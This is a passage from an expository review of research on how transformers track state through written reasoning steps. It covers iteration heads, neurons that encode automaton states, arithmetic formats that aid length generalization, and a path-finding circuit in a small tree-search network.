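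How a model represents positions also matters. The networks of Cabannes and colleagues learned a separate vector for each absolute position. Many current models, including Llama and Qwen, use rotary encoding, which rotates every query and key by angles proportional to its position. The match between a query and a key then depends on the distance between them, so a head can easily learn to attend, say, exactly 20 places back. In the layout above, item xₜ is L places behind the token sₜ₋₁ at every step of a problem, but this distance changes with the input length.

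*Learning Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought State Tracking in a Solvable Transformer Model* (Forner, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) studies the case with rotary encoding and a fixed L. The network has one attention head, which learns to look L places back, and a simplified MLP with one learnable matrix for each possible input item. The items are permutations, and the state is the current position of a single object that they move. As in the iteration head, attention doesn't need to fetch the current state, because it is the token the network is currently processing.

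With so few parts, Forner and colleagues could derive equations for how the network learns. They follow A, the average share of attention on the correct item, and two measures of the matrices: R, how well each matrix matches its own permutation, and S, how well it matches the others. Training starts with A = 1/L, which is no better than chance, and with R and S at zero. Up to a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more accurate, the equations say that

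- A grows at a rate proportional to A(1 − A)(R − S), and
- R − S grows at a rate proportional to A.

Attention therefore can't improve until the matrices have begun to distinguish the permutations, and the matrices learn to do this only slowly while attention is spread over all the items. For a while the network applies a blend of all the permutations in the input. Once attention starts to favour the correct permutation, attention and the matrices quickly improve each other. Simulations averaged over 100 runs matched the equations closely.

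Accuracy on the final state rises more abruptly still, because one wrong state usually spoils all the later ones. If the network gets each step right with probability ρ, and there are N possible states, the probability that the last of L states is correct is approximately

((N − 1)/N) × ((Nρ − 1)/(N − 1))ᴸ + 1/N

With five states and 20 steps, a network that is right 90% of the time at each step ends on the correct state about 26% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. At 99% per step this rises to 82%, and at 99.9% to 98%. So a sudden jump in the final score can come from a gradual improvement in finding and applying the next item.

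The network of Forner and colleagues is much simpler than a real transformer, with fixed embeddings and a purpose-built MLP. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that one-layer transformers can learn by gradient descent to track states with written steps. How far they generalize to longer inputs depends on the algebraic structure of the task. When they don't generalize far enough directly, a network can train on its own longer solutions and double the length it can handle at each stage. These results leave open whether a model with rotary position embeddings that has to handle inputs of every length ends up with an iteration head.

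### The search in pretrained models

Few researchers have looked for iteration heads in pretrained language models. As of late 2026, no study appears to have shown such a head finding an end marker, subtracting positions and fetching the next item. A few studies have found heads that do the last of these steps, attending to the next unused item while the model writes.

The closest match comes from Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*. They hid up to 20 short records, each giving a city's audit score, in long passages and asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B how many there were, having the models either answer directly or reason first. When the models answered directly, certain heads spread their attention over most of the records. When the models reasoned, they listed the records one by one, and just before each new entry a set of heads attended mainly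 to the next record in the passage. In one example with ten records, about 90% of a Qwen head's attention to the records went to the next one to be listed.

Switching these heads off raised the rate at which the models failed to list the next record by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers raised it by only 10 and 7 points. In Qwen, however, the set contained 128 heads, compared with the single second-layer head in the toy circuit.

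To find out how the models determine which record comes next, Shan and colleagues copied the internal state from one list entry to the entry before it. A model that had just listed the third record and received the state from the fourth should then skip to the fifth. Qwen did so in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, and they nearly always continued correctly from there. The lists weren't numbered, so the models couldn't read their place from a written index, which many reasoning traces include.

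This shows that the state at the last entry determines where the model attends next, but not which part of the state is responsible. Shan and colleagues note that the state contains both the count and the content of the record. If the model uses the count, the mechanism would be something like an iteration head, which attends to item number t. If it uses the content, a simpler method would work. After copying the fourth record, the model could find that record in the passage and attend to the next one, much as an induction head does. The toy tasks rule out this second method because their inputs are mostly repeated 0s and 1s, and the written states needn't resemble the inputs.

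Shan and colleagues also trained a four-layer transformer from scratch to count particular characters in scrambled Shakespeare text by first listing each occurrence in order. It reached 95% accuracy, against 21% for the same network without the list, and heads that attend to the next occurrence formed in its last layer. The same character can occur many times, so the last one written doesn't determine which occurrence comes next, and the network must have had some other way to track its position in the text.

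Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, saw attention move in a similar way when models received letters one at a time and had to say which of two letters had appeared more often. In selected reasoning traces from Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 models, attention passed through the letters in order as the model counted them, and in one Gemma trace it passed through them again as the model checked its work. Xue and colleagues did not intervene on the heads, so this is weaker evidence than the ablations.

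The clearest account of how a pretrained model keeps its place comes from a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed it a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter in every panel with a given shape, such as a heart. After each answer, a small group of heads matches the letter just written to the panel it came from. At the comma that follows, the model marks that panel as its current position, which the paper calls a cursor, and then chooses the nearest unused matching panel after it. Like an iteration head, the model recomputes its place at every step from what it has written. If it instead passed a hidden counter from one answer to the next, it would soon run out of layers.

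To check that the bookmark came from the match, Gandikota and colleagues moved the last letter one panel to the right in the version of the image that these heads used for matching. The model then skipped a panel in 84% of cases. Making the same change for random heads had no effect.

The experimenters also tested whether the model was keeping a count. They took the state at the comma after the model had listed letters from panels 2 and 4, and inserted it into a run on a different strip, where the hearts were in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6 and the model had written nothing yet. If the model used a count of two, it would skip two hearts and answer from panel 3. If it used its last position, panel 4, it would answer from panel 6. With the state from layer 20, it answered from panel 6 in 98% of cases. States from layers 13 to 18 mostly led it to panel 3, so the model does count its answers in these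 earlier layers, but by the time it chooses the next panel it relies on a position in the image instead. An iteration head would have used the count. When the experimenters filled in only the second heart's letter as the answer so far, the model went on to the third heart in 93% of cases, although a count of one would have sent it to the second again.

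## How the next result is computed from the previous one

Once attention has brought the next input item to the position where it is needed, the network must combine it with the previous result. In the two-layer networks with iteration heads, the second MLP did most of this computation. Zhang, Du and colleagues (*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, 2025) traced the same step to individual neurons in a 12-layer network.

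### Tracking 60 states

A finite-state machine, or automaton, consists of a set of input symbols, a set of states, a starting state, and a transition rule that gives the next state for every combination of current state and input symbol. The automaton for parity has two states. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues built larger automata from groups. A group is a set with a rule that combines any two elements into a third, such as addition or the composition of permutations, and in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. The elements serve as both inputs and states, and the transition rule combines the next input with the current state. All three groups have 60 elements:

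- Z60 is the numbers 0 to 59, added modulo 60. The order of the inputs doesn't matter.
- A4 × Z5 consists of pairs. One half is an even permutation of four objects (one that an even number of swaps can produce), and the other is a number from 0 to 4, added modulo 5. Order matters.
- A5 is the 60 even permutations of five objects. Order matters here too.

A fixed-depth network could in principle handle the first two groups at any length without writing steps, but it could not handle A5 this way if TC⁰ differs from NC¹, as conjectured.

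The experimenters trained one-layer networks on sequences of up to 100 items. Some had to write out the states, and the others had to label each input item with the state reached so far, so all of them trained on the same information. The transformer that wrote states learned all three groups at every length. So did the LSTM, an older type of network that passes a memory vector from one item to the next. The transformer that labelled its input failed on long sequences, as did S4 and Mamba, two newer designs that also carry a memory vector. Running the transformer's layer repeatedly, or giving it extra tokens without content, only delayed the failure to longer sequences. These results are for one-layer networks, and having only one layer particularly handicaps a transformer that labels the input directly, because combining neighbours in pairs takes several layers.

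A network might write correct states but ignore them and work from the input alone. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues trained models on sequences whose items all came from one part of the group, such as the numbers below 30, and tested them on sequences that mixed the parts. The transformer with written states scored perfectly, but the LSTM did not.

### From the input item to the next state

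For the analysis of the circuit, the experimenters trained a network with the architecture of GPT-2 small on A5 sequences of 2 to 20 items. The prompt lists the items, then a colon, then the states written so far, so the latest state is already at the current position. They replaced the activation of one MLP layer or attention head at a time with its value from a prompt that leads to a different next state. The largest effects came from the first MLP at the position of the next item and from the last few MLPs at the current position. The update therefore runs as follows:

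1. The first MLP turns the item's token into a form that later layers can use.
2. Attention heads copy this information to the position of the latest state.
3. The last MLPs combine the item with the state and raise the logit of the next state.

When Zhang and colleagues blocked attention from the current position to the item, the accuracy of a probe for that item fell from above 0.9 to almost zero. Other heads collected information about all the items at the colon, where later positions could read it, but this route evidently couldn't supply the right item on its own. Individual attention heads had little effect, possibly because several do the same job. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how the network keeps track of which item is next.

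The last MLP accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct state's logit, measured with the logit lens. This measurement includes only what each layer adds directly to the output, not how lower layers prepare the last layer's input.

### Neurons that stand for a state

An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σⱼ f(x · kⱼ) vⱼ

Here x is the residual stream, kⱼ determines what neuron j responds to, f is a nonlinear function, and vⱼ is the vector neuron j adds to the stream when active.

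There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations of item and current state, and 60 of them lead to any given next state. In Z60, for instance, the result 5 comes from item 0 with state 5, item 1 with state 4, item 2 with state 3, and so on. For each neuron, Zhang and colleagues multiplied its activation on every combination by the amount its output raises the logit of the resulting state. They compared the neuron's 60 highest-scoring combinations with the 60 that lead to each state, and assigned the neuron to a state if at least a fifth of its top 60 matched. On average, one in 60 would match by chance.

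By this test, 90.0% of the neurons in the last layer belonged to a state, compared with 79.6% in the layer below and 38.7% two layers below. Only about 15.5% of the last layer's neurons matched perfectly. The test is also easy to pass, because the score includes the neuron's output. A neuron that was equally active for every combination but always promoted state 5 would match perfectly.

Two other measures avoid this problem by looking only at which neurons are active. If N and N′ are the sets of neurons that two prompts activate, then

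compression = |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|, for prompts that lead to the same state

distinction = 1 − |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|, for prompts that lead to different states

Both measures are 1 if prompts with the same next state activate the same neurons and prompts with different next states activate entirely different ones. If two prompts with the same next state each activate 100 neurons and share 99 of them, they activate 101 distinct neurons in total, so compression is 99/101, or 0.98. The average over both measures was 0.991 for A5 and above 0.99 for the other groups. A network the size of GPT-2 large gave similar results. Different histories that end in the same state therefore become nearly indistinguishable inside the network, as they would in an automaton.

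The set of active neurons is less consistent from one written step to the next. About 80% of the most active neurons in the last layer belonged to the correct state, but these were only about a quarter of the neurons assigned to that state. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the network uses different neurons for the same state at different steps.

The last layer probably doesn't do the whole update. A neuron adds up its inputs before applying f. If the stream held only the item and the old state, separately, a neuron for the result 5 would have to respond more strongly to state 4 than to state 3 when the item is 1, and the reverse when the item is 2. A single sum can't do both, so lower layers must already have partly combined the item and the old state.

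A one-layer network can use a lookup table instead. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* proves that, for groups in which exactly one item leads from any state to any other, training produces one neuron for each combination of item and state. Each neuron has large positive weights for its own item and state and large negative weights for the others. It is strongly active when both match, but when only one matches, the positive and negative weights cancel. A group with 60 elements would need 3,600 neurons, more than the 3,072 in one MLP layer of GPT-2 small.

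### False written states

If the network computes each state from the last one written, a false state should make it get the next one wrong. Zhang and colleagues put errors in the written states and checked the next state. Errors further back made almost no difference. When the preceding state was false, accuracy fell to 0.017, about what guessing among 60 states would give. This is expected, because in a group the same item always takes two different states to two different results, so correctly updating a false state never gives the true next state. But the score counts only the true next state as correct, so it can't show whether the network updated the false state correctly or failed in some other way.

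Training on sequences with this kind of error raised accuracy to 0.896. The network seems to recover the true state from its hidden activations. It had already computed which state should come next at the position before the false token, and that information remained there after the experimenters changed the text. Probes at the current position could decode the false state until the last layer, where they could decode the correct next state with an accuracy of 0.943. When Zhang and colleagues blocked attention to the earlier position in the last layer alone, this accuracy fell to nearly zero. The same block made little difference in a network trained without errors.

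This protects against errors planted from outside. When a network makes its own mistake, the activations behind the false token will often contain the same mistake, but they may still hold useful information. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* reports that patching the hidden state of a single reasoning token into a run where the model answers the same question directly could lead to the right answer, even when the written solution was wrong. States from correct solutions contained the necessary information more often, and states from verbs and names worked better than those from numbers and operators. The inserted state may therefore prompt the model to reason afresh about the question, which it could still read, instead of supplying a missing value.

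### Changing the state without changing the text

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether a model applies the normal update to a wrong state. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track states in two mathematical groups of eight elements each. The model writes each state as two letters, one of which stands for a bit that depends on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped this bit in the layer 12 residual stream at that letter's position, without changing the letter itself.

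The model's next bit followed from the edited state in 80% of cases for one group and 91% for the other. Random edits of the same kind had this effect about 2% of the time. For a fine-tuned Mistral model, the rates for the two groups were 93% and 94%.

When the experimenters kept the edit and changed the next move, the output changed to match the new move, so the edit had not merely pushed the model towards a particular answer. They also transplanted the state from a text in which a different result had followed it. In the first group, the model applied the current move to the transplanted state in 80% of cases and repeated the old result in 20%. The model therefore updates whatever state is at that position, even if the printed letter contradicts it.

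Unlike in the network of Zhang and colleagues, another letter comes between the old bit and the new one, so attention has to bring the old bit to the position where the model produces the new one. In the first group, blocking one attention link in layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect. In the second, blocking any single link removed at most 24%, and blocking four together removed about 69%.

### Written states that go out of date

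A written state can also become false because something changed after the model wrote it. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, had Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B manage files and forbade them to touch locked ones. Sometimes a message announced that a file's lock had been switched, but not whether the file was now locked. The models had to work that out from the history, which stayed in the prompt.

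When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with about 2% when it reasoned before each command. Removing its earlier reasoning from the prompt made no clear difference in episodes of eight turns, so the model could work out the state again from the events. In episodes of sixteen turns, keeping the earlier reasoning helped.

Old notes can do harm when the model doesn't reason again. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and a later message announced a switch that locked it. Without new reasoning, the model moved the locked file in 31 cases, versus 10 when the prompt left out the notes. With new reasoning, it still moved the locked file in 21. In all 21, the same file had been switched before, which suggests that the model confused the new message with an earlier one. In a rerun, numbering the messages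 reduced the errors from 26 to 13.

The next action also depended on more than a single written value. When the experimenters swapped in reasoning written for a history with the opposite lock value, Qwen3-8B usually followed that reasoning instead of the actual history. Editing just the sentences that stated the lock value changed the action in only one case. Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly when the lock had never changed, but the swapped reasoning had little effect once the lock had switched.

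### Skipped states

Real solutions often leave out steps. Zhang and colleagues imitated this by randomly omitting intermediate states from the training sequences. Probes at the current position could then read the next state and the two after it, with later states becoming readable in higher layers.

The network seems to reach the later state through successive updates rather than by jumping straight to it. When the experimenters suppressed the next state, the one after it also became almost unreadable. The number of steps such a network can skip should therefore depend on how many layers it has for each update.

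Networks that never write states can compute the result differently. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that language models trained to compose permutations learned one of two methods. One closely resembles the pairing of neighbours described earlier. The other first works out whether the final permutation is even or odd, which rules out some possible answers, and then uses pairing to find the right one.

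### Sequences longer than those in training

An automaton works equally well on an input of any length, but the trained transformer does not. Zhang and colleagues trained it on sequences of up to 20 items and tested it on longer ones:

| Number of items | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with written states | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

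The LSTM scored 1.00 at every length. The transformer in this test had no position encoding, and versions with absolute or relative position encodings hardly generalized. Beyond the trained number of steps, a smaller share of the active neurons in the last layer belonged to the correct state. On sequences only slightly longer than those in training, this share rose again in the final steps, so Zhang and colleagues doubt that activating the right neurons is the main difficulty.

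*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* suggests that the difficulty lies in attention, which has to pick out one item from a growing number as the text gets longer. The MLP only has to combine that item with one state, whatever the length. The study's one-layer networks were trained on five steps. They remained almost perfect at 160 steps with a cyclic group of six elements, but soon failed with permutations of five objects.

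In the cyclic group, only one item leads from a given state to the next, so the network has to find that item. But of the 120 permutations of five objects, 24 move an object from the second place to the fifth. Attending to the wrong one of these still gives the right answer, so training doesn't force attention to become precise, and in a longer text the extra items then outweigh the correct one. These tasks also gave every step a name that attention could match, unlike the sequences of Zhang and colleagues. Other ways of laying out the steps can also help a network handle longer inputs.

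## How the layout of steps helps attention find the right one

To update a running result, a network has to pick the right earlier token from many that look alike. In a sum of two 100-digit numbers, each digit occurs about 20 times, so an attention head can't find the right 7 by matching on the digit alone. It has to match some other property that only the right 7 has, and the layout of the text determines how easy that is.

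For *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained small transformers to copy sequences. When no token occurred twice, models trained on sequences of up to 40 tokens copied sequences of 50 perfectly. An induction head is enough for this, since the last token written has only one match in the input. When the sequences contained only two different tokens, models failed on sequences longer than those they were trained on. With so few different tokens, the last one written has many matches, so the model has to work out its place by counting.

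Iteration heads find their place by subtracting positions, but position vectors that support this arithmetic for 20 tokens may not support it for 50. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe tasks in RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations a transformer layer can easily carry out. A RASP-L program may compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but it may not add or subtract positions. They conjecture that a transformer can handle inputs longer than those it was trained on if a short RASP-L program solves the task and the training examples are varied enough to rule out shorter, wrong programs. A good layout helps meet the first condition by removing the need for arithmetic on positions.

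### One sum in three layouts

In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained networks of about 10 million parameters on sums in different formats. One change was to write the answer backwards, starting with the units. Zhou and colleagues also put an index hint, a letter that marks the column, before every digit. The table shows 653 + 49 in the three layouts, with the digits the network has to add next in bold.

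| Layout | Text so far | Next digit | Digits that decide the carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | **6**53 + 49 = | 7 | 5, 4, 3 and 9 |
| Plain | 6**5**3 + **4**9 = 7 | 0 | 3 and 9 |
| Plain | 65**3** + 4**9** = 70 | 2 | none |
| Reversed | 65**3** + 4**9** = | 2 | none |
| Reversed | 6**5**3 + **4**9 = 2 | 0 | 3 and 9 |
| Reversed | **6**53 + 49 = 20 | 7 | 5, 4 and the written 0 |
| Reversed with hints | a6b5c**3** + a0b4c**9** = c | 2 | none |
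| Reversed with hints | a6b**5**c3 + a0b**4**c9 = c2b | 0 | 3 and 9 |
| Reversed with hints | a**6**b5c3 + a**0**b4c9 = c2b0a | 7 | 5, 4 and the written 0 |

In plain order, the first digit of the answer can depend on every digit of the question. Here the 6 becomes a 7 because a carry runs from 3 + 9 through 5 + 4. In reversed order, each step needs only two digits and a carry. With 10,000 training examples of sums of up to three digits, the accuracy of Lee and colleagues' networks levelled off slightly above 85% in plain order. In reversed order, the networks reached almost perfect accuracy with a few thousand examples.

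Reversing the answer doesn't help a head find the digits, though. The 9 is one position before the equals sign, while the 4 is three positions before the written 2, so the digit to fetch moves two positions further back at each step. The distance to the first number also depends on the length of the second. A network trained on reversed sums of one-digit and three-digit numbers could not add two-digit or four-digit numbers.

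With index hints, the network can look up a letter instead of a distance. Zhou and colleagues wrote a RASP-L program that does this:

1. At each digit of the second number, take the letter before it, find the same letter in the first number, and fetch the digit that follows. At the 4, the letter is b, which leads to the 5. Store the sum of the pair, 9, at the position of the 4.
2. After writing b in the answer, find the b in the second number and fetch the sum stored just after it.
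3. Fetch the sum from the previous column as well. If it is above 9, add a carry. If it is exactly 9, add a carry only if the last digit written was 0.

The lookups in the first two steps are induction steps that match on the column letter. The program shows that a transformer could easily do this, but Zhou and colleagues didn't check whether their trained networks work this way.

They tested the format on 50-digit sums where a carry runs through every digit. With hints and reversed answers, most networks trained on sums of more than 40 digits answered every test sum correctly. Without hints, networks did no better than chance on problems only five tokens longer than those in training. With hints and answers in normal order, networks could handle longer random sums, where carries are mostly short, but failed on long carries unless the training data included many of them.

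The same idea works for parity. For the input a0b0c1d1e0, the network writes + c − d +, giving the letter of each 1 followed by the running parity (plus means even). All the networks trained on up to 40 bits had perfect accuracy on 50 bits. A scratchpad that recorded only the sum of the bits modulo 10 before the answer produced no significant generalization, so a written step doesn't help much if it leaves the hard lookup in place.

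### Giving matching digits the same position

Index hints can be fragile. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which networks that differed only in their random seed ranged from nearly perfect on 100-digit sums to 0% on 90-digit sums. Results also depend on the position encoding. *Position as Probability* (2025) compares earlier results for networks trained with hints on up to 40 digits. It lists their accuracy on 100-digit sums as 99% with FIRE, an encoding that learns how to weight distances, and 0% with rotary encoding.

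Researchers can also encode each digit's column in its position embedding instead of adding letters to the text. McLeish and colleagues write all the numbers backwards and give each digit an extra vector, the Abacus embedding, for its place in its own number. All the units digits share one vector, all the tens digits another, and so on. During training, the count starts from a random number between 1 and 100, so that the vectors for high places are trained even when the sums are short. After one day of training on a single GPU, networks trained on numbers of up to 20 digits reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. Adding the input again at every layer and reusing the same layers several times raised average accuracy on sums longer than those in training from 92.9% to 99.1%.

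Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, use a similar method without reversing the question. Their numbering of 653 + 049 = 0702, with the answer reversed, looks like this:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position number | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose the network has written 2 and 0 and must now write the 7. The last token, the 0, has position number 7. One attention head attends to the two digits numbered 6, which are 6 and 0, and so gets the sum without a carry. Another attends to the three digits numbered 7, which are 5, 4 and the written 0. The 5 and 4 add to 9, which isn't enough to tell whether there is a carry, but the written 0 means that the column's total was 10, so there is one. The next digit is therefore 6 + 0 + 1 = 7. Attention maps of a trained network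 with one layer and two heads show the heads doing these two separate tasks, as in a network that Cho and colleagues constructed by hand.

At every step the heads need only the current position number and the one below it, so the query is the same however long the numbers are. According to Cho and colleagues' proof, a one-layer network with 37-dimensional vectors could add numbers of more than 1,000 digits. Without any position information, a one-layer network can't distinguish 653 + 49 from 356 + 49, and its best possible accuracy on five-digit sums is 0.13%.

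In the experiments, models trained on sums of up to 10 digits could add 70-digit numbers, and models trained on up to 30 digits could add 200-digit numbers, the longest tested, where success meant a median accuracy above 95% over several runs. With index hints, which Cho and colleagues reimplemented, models trained on up to 30 digits succeeded only up to 50 digits and failed completely from 70. One-layer networks couldn't learn the hinted format, as expected if it requires the two stages of an induction head.

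Position numbers can also describe a grid. Cho and colleagues numbered the rows and columns of a Minesweeper board and trained networks to write the number of neighbouring mines in each empty cell. Networks trained on boards up to 9 cells wide stayed above 98% accuracy up to a width of 12 and were still near 90% at 14.

### Steps that need only nearby text

A scratchpad can also make the lookup easier by keeping what the next step needs nearby. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) introduced the scratchpad for transformers and trained models to write out long addition. For 29 + 57, the first line is "2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0", where C is the carry. The next two are "2 + 5 , 6 C: 1" and ", 8 6 C: 0". Each line drops the digits already added, so the next two digits to add are always directly before the plus sign and the comma in the line above, where an attention head can find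 them without counting steps.

Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to a billion parameters on sums of one to eight digits, then tested them on sums of nine and ten digits. Models of every size failed without a scratchpad, but with one, accuracy improved as the models got larger.

However, this format replaces one lookup with another, because the network has to copy the remaining digits into every line. Lee and colleagues used a more detailed scratchpad and asked a network trained on sums of up to three digits for 8465 + 3541. It miscopied the numbers as 846 and 351, then added those correctly. Even when the researchers supplied every intermediate step, leaving only the answer's digits to copy, the network wrote 1206 instead of 12006.

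*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) also finds that grouping the right digits speeds up learning. Its small networks learned to add four numbers, such as 811 + 856 + 239 + 313. Training took about 60,000 iterations when the networks answered directly. It took 10,000 when they first rewrote the sum as 100(8 + 8 + 2 + 3) + 10(1 + 5 + 3 + 1) + 1(1 + 6 + 9 + 3), which puts the digits of each column together. It took 1,000 when they also wrote out the total for each column. Neither format made the networks learn the digits in the order of long addition, from the units upwards.

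Another approach is to change attention so that it favours recent tokens, commonly by subtracting r(i − j) from the score between position i and an earlier position j, where r is a fixed positive number. With r = 0.5, moving a token ten places further back divides its weight by about 150. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) combines this bias with a scratchpad of written states. If a head can attend to little besides the latest state and the current input, the network has to update the state one input at a time. Networks trained this way kept working when the test inputs came from a different distribution, unlike networks that had learned parallel shortcuts, but they lacked the shortcuts' speed. The bias also requires the next input to be close to the latest state. In the layout of the iteration-head experiments, the next item is as many places back as the input is long, so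 a strong bias would give it very little weight.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, call a scratchpad inductive if each new state follows from the previous state and the question by the same rule. A 50-step solution is then 50 short problems of the same form, so making a solution longer doesn't make any step harder. Their networks generalized from training lengths of 30 bits to between 50 and 55 bits on parity, and from 10 to 18 or from 4 to 26 digits on addition, depending on the method. This is much further than the state-tracking network, which collapsed a few steps beyond its training length, although the tasks and formats differ.

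Counting is an especially simple case because each step needs only the last number written and the number at which to stop. Zhou and colleagues trained networks to count from one number to another, with a single token per number. Networks trained on sequences of up to 60 or more were nearly perfect at 150. Given random numbers in place of the correct sequence, they nearly always wrote one more than the last number, so they were using the last written token and not a hidden count of steps. Most of the remaining errors came from stopping too early.

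### Copying the whole tape

Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, extended this approach to any algorithm. A Turing machine changes only one square of its tape at a time, so a model can simulate it by copying the whole tape at every step with a small edit. The steps for 4324 + 139 are:

- 432e+13j(1,3)
- 43c+1d(0,63)
- 4d+b(0,463)
- e+^(0,4463)

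The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the digits that the step adds. In the first line, e and j are 4 and 9, which add up to 13, so the brackets contain the carry 1 and the result so far, 3. The second line adds 2, 3 and the carry to get 6. The symbol ^ marks a number that has no digits left.

Most of the work is now copying, and the network can match several tokens at once instead of one. In Hou and colleagues' theoretical construction, each position collects the last few tokens, such as 4324 instead of just 4, and a head finds an earlier place with the same tokens and copies what came next. To support this, some heads in the trained networks could attend only to the nearest one to six tokens, while the others could attend to the whole text but had no position information. The method fails if the same string occurs twice, so the proof assumes that this never happens.

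The networks trained on numbers of up to 50 digits. At 100 digits, accuracy was 98% on addition and about 97% on multiplication by a one-digit or three-digit number. Earlier networks had hardly generalized to longer inputs on such multiplication. The same kind of scratchpad also let a network perform gradient descent on 80 data points after training on at most 50, with over 95% of the answers correct to within 0.02. For randomly generated Turing machines, networks predicted the next tape almost perfectly at two to three times the training length. This experiment tested only single steps, so it doesn't show that a network could run such a machine for long without accumulating errors. Results at the longer lengths also varied considerably between training runs.

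### Longer text and narrower formats

These layouts make the text longer. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a three-digit sum took 13 tokens in plain format, 15 reversed, 64 with a simple scratchpad and 281 with a detailed one. The detailed scratchpad needed the fewest examples to reach perfect accuracy, about 1,000 compared with 2,000 for the simple one, but those examples contained 281,000 tokens compared with 128,000. The reversed format needed more examples than either but used the fewest tokens. Index hints double the length of the answer. Turing Programs produce the longest text, with nearly 16,000 tokens to add two 100-digit numbers in the format above. Hou and colleagues regard their results mainly as evidence that generalizing to longer inputs is possible. A recent survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), notes that long scratchpads can become hard to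 use reliably.

Most of the formats also depend on knowing the structure of the task in advance. Columns of digits have an obvious numbering, but Cho and colleagues leave open how to number the tokens of ordinary language. A scratchpad that looks sensible can make answers worse. Zhou and colleagues' networks were good at finding the most frequent letter in a sequence when they answered directly, but their final answers were worse with either of two scratchpads, one of which listed the letters in order of appearance.

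In pretrained models, a new format can also conflict with what the model has already learned. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model, Davinci, on 1,000 examples of each format:

| Task | Plain | Reversed | Simple scratchpad | Detailed scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 34% | 80.9% | 88.7% | 99.5% |
| Subtraction | 84.8% | 66.0% | 15.4% | 99.5% |

They suspect that the model had to unlearn the usual way of writing subtraction.

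In all these experiments, people designed the layout and trained the networks to reproduce it. The results therefore don't show whether a model trained with reinforcement learning and rewarded only for correct answers would start labeling its steps by itself. There is some evidence that labels help reasoning models when someone else supplies them. In the file-lock experiments, for example, Qwen3-8B made half as many errors when the experimenters numbered the messages.

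## Finding paths in graphs one written node at a time

A good layout can turn a long sum or parity problem into many easy steps, but finding a route through a graph doesn't break up this way. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and in a directed graph each edge leads in one direction only. Take a small tree whose edges the prompt lists in random order:

7→3, 4→6, 9→4, 3→8, 7→1, 9→7, 4→2, 3→5

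The route from 9 to 8 is 9, 7, 3, 8. Edges lead from 9 to both 4 and 7, and nothing in these two edges favours 7. The reason to choose 7 is the edge 3→8, later in the route. A model that writes the route node by node has to choose between 4 and 7 before it has written anything that could help.

### Climbing from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, worked out how a small network chooses each node of a path. They trained a transformer with six layers and one attention head per layer on binary trees of 16 nodes, in which each node leads to at most two others, its children. The prompt lists the edges, then the goal, then the root, and the network writes the path from root to goal. The goal is always a leaf, a node without children. After training on 150,000 trees, the network wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new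 ones.

Every node in a tree except the root has exactly one parent, so the route is easy to find from the bottom up. The network does this each time it has to write a node:

1. The head in layer 1 copies the source of each edge to the position of its target, as a previous-token head does. The position of the 8 in 3→8 then holds both numbers. The same head copies the goal to the current position.
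2. In each later layer, a "deduction head" finds the edge that ends in the node it has reached and fetches that edge's source. This is an induction head in reverse. Given A B and, later, another B, it returns A.
3. When the chain reaches the current node, the network writes the node just below it.

Applied to the small tree, the circuit works like this:

| Current node | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Node written |
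|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 7 | 8 | 3 | 7 | | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | | | 8 |

Before writing each node, the network starts again from the goal and climbs toward the last written node, which only marks where the climb should end. Each written node shortens the climb by one edge, so the first node needs the most layers.

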